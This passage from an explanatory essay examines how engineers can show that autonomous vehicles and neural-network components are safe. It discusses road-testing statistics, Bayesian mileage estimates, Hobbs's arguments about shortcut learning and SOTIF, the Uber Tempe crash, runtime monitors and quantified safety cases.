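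Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a company may have to redesign its car after a fatal crash, which could make its earlier data on deaths obsolete. They do see a case for treating the overall failure rate as constant while engineers retrain the network, if a simple safety system without machine learning can stop the car whenever the network errs. This is only an approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors, and the safety system may catch fewer of them.

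New places raise the same difficulty. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas. It varies much less than the human rate does, which is encouraging for expansion to similar cities. But none of the five gets much snow, and in July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, which gets plenty. It had also begun testing its system on a new Hyundai model.

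On Embedded, Hobbs discussed situations so rare that hardly any car meets them, citing Koopman's papers on the "long tail" without naming him. No particular car is likely to have an aircraft land on the road in front of it, but over ten years some car somewhere will. Hobbs asked whether developers should teach every car to handle this, given the limited memory on board. He also described an example from UL 4600 in which someone outside a burning building summons their car by phone, and it has to drive on the wrong side of the road among fire hoses and people milling about.

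Such events are rare individually but not collectively. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in a billion miles, a fleet would meet one of them every 100,000 miles. That would be about 2,700 times over Waymo's record, yet about 7,600 of the kinds would never have come up. The record would still give a fair estimate of the overall crash rate on those roads, because it samples odd situations in proportion to how often they occur. But engineers could not learn from it how the car handles the kinds it has yet to meet, and fixing one kind after an incident would remove only a ten-thousandth of the problem.

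Construction zones are far more common than aircraft on the road, and autonomous vehicles still have trouble with them. A passenger quoted by Understanding AI said the Waymo that blocked the Miami on-ramp had reached the edge of its service area because of construction and braked abruptly. Waymo's crash statistics don't count the incident because no crash followed, and they exclude both Miami and freeways anyway.

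### Adding evidence from before the road tests

RAND's calculation uses only a car's mileage and leaves out everything else an engineer knows about it. Strigini told Jones that this is unrealistic, since nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. He and his colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. In the conservative version, engineers state only how confident they are, before road testing, that the car has met a given goal. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence.

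In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to prove is merely that the car is no worse than they are. If there are no deaths, the worst case is that a car which meets the goal only just meets it, while a car which misses it is only just worse than a human driver and so very hard to tell apart from an acceptable one. For 95% confidence, this gives approximately:

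Miles needed = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Here θ is the engineers' initial confidence that the car meets the goal, p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the goal. Engineers who start out 90% confident need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. Those who start out 50% confident need about 273 million, nearly the same as RAND's figure, and those who start out 10% confident need 476 million. No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the goal.

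The reduction in required miles disappears quickly once people die. After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, even at 90% initial confidence, compared with RAND's 5 billion. Waymo's record would be just about enough for an engineer who began with 50% confidence, if neither of the two deaths counted. If both counted, it would not be enough for an engineer who began with 90% confidence.

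So the result depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simulation and on conventional checks of the simple safety system that stops the car. They would also consider what fraction of similar systems, checked the same way, proved free of safety faults after long use. Driverless cars have only a short history of this kind. In the 2025 thread, Strigini still defended RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free mileage.

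The method can also carry miles over to a new city or software version, if engineers can say how likely it is that the new one is at least as safe as the old. Suppose the old version has just completed its 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. It can need more because the calculation starts from a weaker belief, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, rather than that it probably meets the goal. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 19 million miles would take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months, and the software could not change in the meantime.

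## What neural networks add to the problem, and what Hobbs would accept instead

An engineer who changes a line of an ordinary program can read it and work out what else it might affect, but can learn almost nothing like this from reading a retrained network's weights. Hobbs's comments on machine learning in the Embedded interview are about the problems this causes.

### Learning the wrong thing

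Hobbs's main example is a car company in southern Germany whose autonomous cars learned to drive round its test track perfectly. The company then built an identical track elsewhere in Germany, and the cars could not get round it. They had learned to steer by the advertising boards instead of the road, for instance turning right at a Coca-Cola advert, and the second track had different adverts. Hobbs said he was certain of this because he knew the people involved. He did not name them or the company, so outsiders cannot check the details.

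Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Training rewards a network for using anything in the data that predicts the right answer, whether or not it has to do with the task.

More laps of the first track would not have exposed the fault. If the cars had driven there for 300,000 hours without a failure, the formula for failure-free operation would have supported a SIL 1 claim, but the claim would have been sound only for cars that stayed on that track. The same mismatch between past and future use destroyed Ariane 5. But an engineer reading an ordinary program would have noticed an instruction to look for a Coca-Cola advert. With a network, the engineers could only compare the two tracks, and they would naturally have compared the bends and road markings, because they didn't know the network was using the adverts.

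Still, driving on the second track was a test, and it revealed the fault. Covering the adverts on the first track would have revealed it sooner and with less effort, if anyone had suspected them.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain (2022) illustrates the title term of *Intellectual Debt* with aspirin, which came into use in the late 19th century, although scientists could not explain how it worked until the late 20th. Hobbs uses the same example to point out that until someone understood aspirin, nobody could predict how it would interact with another drug. He argues that engineers who combine two trained components likewise cannot predict how they will interact, even if each works very well alone.

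Ordinary software can have such hidden interactions too, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the GPS jammer. Hobbs described a similar trial in 2010, in which jamming GPS in the North Sea made a ship's radar fail. The manufacturer insisted that the radar did not use GPS, but then one of the suppliers said that its component used GPS for timing. Hobbs calls this an "accidental system", because nobody had decided to make the radar depend on GPS. The supplier knew about the dependency when asked, but if two companies each train a network, there may be nobody who knows how the networks interact.

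Engineers can still test the two networks together, but they can't calculate the pair's reliability from separate results. Suppose one network detects pedestrians in camera images, another detects them in radar data, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Both will miss about one pedestrian in a million if their misses are independent, but one in 1,000 if they miss the same pedestrians. Without knowing why each network errs, the engineers have to test the pair to find the actual rate, and test it again whenever they replace either network.

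### Danger without failure

Hobbs's third point concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the study of dangers that arise when every part works as designed. In his invented example, a child on a skateboard rolls downhill towards the road in front of an autonomous car. The car's recognition system identifies a child with 87% probability, and another system correctly measures the child's speed as 15 km/h. But the designers included a rule that children travel that fast only on bicycles. There is no bicycle, so the decision system concludes that the object is probably a blowing paper bag. Braking hard might injure someone in the car behind, so the car does not brake. BlackBerry QNX's *Ten Principles for Building Safe Embedded Software Systems* has a version in which the child is travelling at 22 km/h and the car mistakes her for a dog.

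The neural network in this story gets the right answer. The mistake is in a rule that a person wrote, so the example shows a specification problem that machine learning did not create. Networks make this problem harder to avoid because their answers are never certain, so designers have to write a rule for when to disbelieve them.

Hobbs also discussed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road at night. He said, without giving a source, that Uber had first programmed the car to stop for anything it did not recognise, but it stopped every ten minutes. The company then gave it a list of things to stop for, he said, which included a woman riding a bicycle but not a woman pushing one.

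The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported the board's finding that the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The board also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

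Hobbs is therefore right that the designers overlooked an ordinary situation. But the car did eventually recognise the bicycle, and Hobbs leaves out that the investigators blamed its shifting classifications and poor prediction. The crash is a poor example of a system being dangerous without failing, because this one kept misidentifying what was in front of it.

### The 93% claim

Hobbs told Embedded that a study, "particularly in the medical world", had found that nothing failed in 93% of dangerous situations. He did not name the study, and searches have not found one with that figure. Later in the interview he applied the number to safety standards in general, saying they deal with only the remaining 7%. In his 2025 abstract for ETAPS, he wrote "almost all" without giving a number or a source.

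Even if the figure were correct, a high percentage of accidents in which no component failed might mean that the traditional methods have worked. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, half of them caused by failed components. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the component failures and change nothing else, 55 accidents remain, and no component failed in 50 of them, or 91%.

The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, include any departure from what people expect of a system, even if nobody wrote that expectation down. By that definition, a car that runs over a child has failed even if every component met its specification. They call this a system failure, and they agree with Hobbs that many of the worst recent disasters were system failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.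 But they also consider today's machine-learning components unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failure. If so, "almost all" is probably too strong for systems that rely on neural networks.

The SOTIF argument doesn't depend on the 93% figure, and it is more fundamental than the other two. Shortcut learning and intellectual debt make a failure rate hard to establish, whereas SOTIF raises the possibility that engineers may have established the rate accurately but counted the wrong events. If failures really caused only 7% of dangerous situations, a function that just met the SIL 3 limit would be involved in a dangerous situation about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That is about 14 times as often as its rating suggests, and in the SIL 1 range. Further testing against the same specification would not reveal this, because a tester who checked the skateboard scenario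 would record a pass.

Hobbs's objection is strong against failure rates for components but much weaker against crash records for whole vehicles. QNX's logs contained reports of operating system malfunctions, so they would not include a crash in which a car working as designed hit a child. Crash statistics like Waymo's would include it, but they are available only after the vehicle is on the road.

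### What opacity changes

The formula for failure-free operation does not depend on what is inside a component, so thirty million representative hours without a dangerous failure support a SIL 3 claim as well for a network with fixed weights as for a hand-written program. Hobbs does not identify any new flaw in the arithmetic when he says that testing is becoming "increasingly ineffective".

Nobody can test for 30 million hours, so engineers also review designs, analyse code and sometimes prove parts of it correct. Neural networks undermine these other methods. Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems need the near-complete understanding such methods provide, since testing alone is insufficient "for anything more than everyday risks", but they consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.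 They agree with Hobbs on all of this and explain the reasoning far more fully than he did.

Opacity also makes it harder to show that tests match real use. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, imagine a car that has handled traffic lights correctly for many hours in the United States and Europe. Then it meets one of Québec's horizontal lights with square lamps, or follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The engineers would then realise that their evidence was incomplete.

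Engineers can partly allow for a change in the operational profile by measuring errors separately in different conditions. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on rainy nights and one in 100,000 otherwise. If 1% of its encounters with pedestrians are on rainy nights, it misses about two in 100,000 overall. In a city where the share is 10%, it would miss about 11 in 100,000, and the engineers can calculate this before driving there. But the method works only if they have divided the conditions in ways that affect the network's error rate, and on the German test track nobody would have thought to keep separate figures for each advert.

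### Guarding a network with something simpler

Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful than Hobbs about what engineers can do with a component they don't understand. They would surround the network with simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when necessary, instead of trying to establish that the network is reliable. They note that engineers developed similar methods years ago for bought-in software of uncertain origin. BlackBerry QNX quotes a rule of this kind from the railway standard EN 50128, which requires developers who use off-the-shelf software at SIL 3 and SIL 4 to have a strategy for detecting its failures and protecting the system from them.

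This arrangement greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command no more than once in 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor fails to block no more than one such command in 10,000. Together they let through at most one in ten million hours, which is the SIL 3 limit. For 95% confidence in each figure, the developers need about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command from the network and about 30,000 tests without a miss by the monitor. That gives at least 90% confidence in the combination, with far less testing than the 30 million hours needed to test the system as a whole. However, the monitor's tests must represent the dangerous commands the network actually gives, not just those its developers can think of.

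Hobbs and colleagues use such a monitor in their example, a train whose main computer calculates when to apply power or brakes. The monitor does a much coarser calculation from the same sensors and stops the train if a command looks unsafe. They point out that the stopped train becomes a hazard, because another train might run into it.

The problem is harder for a car. A monitor can calculate stopping distances with simple physics, but it first needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and finding those usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and suggest using different kinds of sensor and network, and dividing the conditions of use into small, well-defined sets, so that less depends on any one network. But if the monitor's network tends to miss the same pedestrians as the main one, the multiplication in the last example is no longer valid.

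### Goals and doubts

Hobbs's alternative mainly concerns how developers should argue that a system is safe. He dislikes standards that prescribe techniques, because a standard takes 10 to 15 years to bring in and by then its techniques are out of date. He prefers goal-based standards such as UL 4600, which let developers build an autonomous vehicle however they like but require them to demonstrate that it is adequately safe. He admits this is harder for everyone, since neither the developers nor the assessor has a checklist. He also thinks the older standards are still useful as guidelines for inexperienced companies, such as a medical start-up that has inherited its software from students.

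The demonstration is a safety case. Hobbs starts with the claim that the product is safe enough to deploy if customers follow its safety manual. He divides this into smaller claims, for example that the developers have identified the hazards and that customers have enough information to use the product safely. Before anyone collects evidence, he asks the assessor, the customer and other interested parties whether the argument would convince them if the evidence existed. They usually ask for additions.

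He insists on this order because people who already believe a claim tend to look only for evidence that supports it. He demonstrates the habit with a game in which players see 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and have to discover the rule by proposing further numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the last, but most players propose 12, 14 and 16, learn that these fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Some groups have carried on past 40 before somebody tried 137 and learned that it fits too. Driving more laps of the German test track was like guessing 12, 14 and 16, and the second track was the first test that, like 137, could show the belief was wrong.

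At QNX, Hobbs's team therefore stopped asking engineers for evidence that a system was safe and asked for evidence that it was not. He says this exposed about 25 problems that their safety cases had missed, but he did not say how serious they were or how many a second ordinary review would have found. The team took the idea to the group responsible for Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments, and the notation can now represent doubts. Kumar, Bagalwadi and McMurran (2026), in *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development*, also report that arguing against a safety case exposed important gaps they would otherwise have missed, though they, like Hobbs, were assessing their own method.

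Doubts can also come from events after a system enters service. In *The Safety Case as a Process Driver*, Hobbs (2024) describes a Canadian flying school that treated each incident report as a challenge to its argument that its procedures were safe. To find dangers that have not happened yet, Hobbs recommends brainstorming by applying keywords, such as "none" or "too late", to each part of a system. He thought the method useless when an assessor first proposed it, but now uses it extensively. Asking "what if it were more?" about a child's speed might well have led a team to consider the skateboard. He accepts that no team will foresee everything.

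### Putting numbers on a safety case

The paper by Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna adds a way of finding the weak points in a safety case. Engineers give each piece of evidence two numbers: x, their confidence that it is sound, and v, how strongly it would support the claim if it were. When two pieces of evidence support a claim independently, and there is no other reason to believe it, the formula is:

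Confidence in the claim = 1 − (1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)

In one example, engineers want to support the claim that a complex algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident in their test results but rate the strength of this evidence at only 17%, because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover the algorithm's possible states. They also have a mathematical proof that would fully support the claim, but nobody has checked it yet and they are only 50% confident that it is right. The formula gives 58% confidence in the claim. Becoming certain of the test results would raise this by less than one percentage point, while becoming 90% confident in the proof would raise it to 92%, so the engineers should spend their time on the proof.

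Hobbs and colleagues also look for weaknesses that affect several parts of an argument at once. The idea came from a real case in which engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. In their invented train example, which has 105 claims, strategies and pieces of evidence, their program flagged that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had approved nearly all the other verification reports too, and when they treated her approvals as doubtful, confidence in the main claim fell by 67.68%. They have not yet tried the technique on a real safety case, and they warn that a reviewer could defeat it by waiting a couple of days before approving an unread report.

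The technique would suit machine learning, although the paper does not apply it there. If the same set of labelled images supports several claims about a network, a mistake in the labels weakens all of them, and an ordinary safety case might not show that the claims depend on the same labels.

A safety case still needs evidence, however, and developers may not be able to obtain it for a network. Without the proof, which engineers seldom have for a large network, confidence in the algorithm example falls from 58% to 15%. The percentages are only illustrative, but the difficulty is real. UL 4600 lets developers choose their techniques but still requires them to show that the result is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, is more optimistic, citing substantial research on compelling safety cases for AI models with narrow tasks. A narrow task makes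 the hazards easier to list and the tests easier to match to real use, but it does not reduce the 30 million hours.

Developers who cannot find the evidence can make a narrower claim. BlackBerry QNX gives the example of an industrial robot that meets SIL 3 only if somebody resets it at least every 20 hours, which lets the engineers focus on making it dependable for that long. A company could similarly limit an autonomous car to certain streets, speeds and weather, or base its claim on a monitor it understands. Hobbs offers no way to reach SIL 3 for a network that must recognise whatever appears on an open road and that no simpler system can check.
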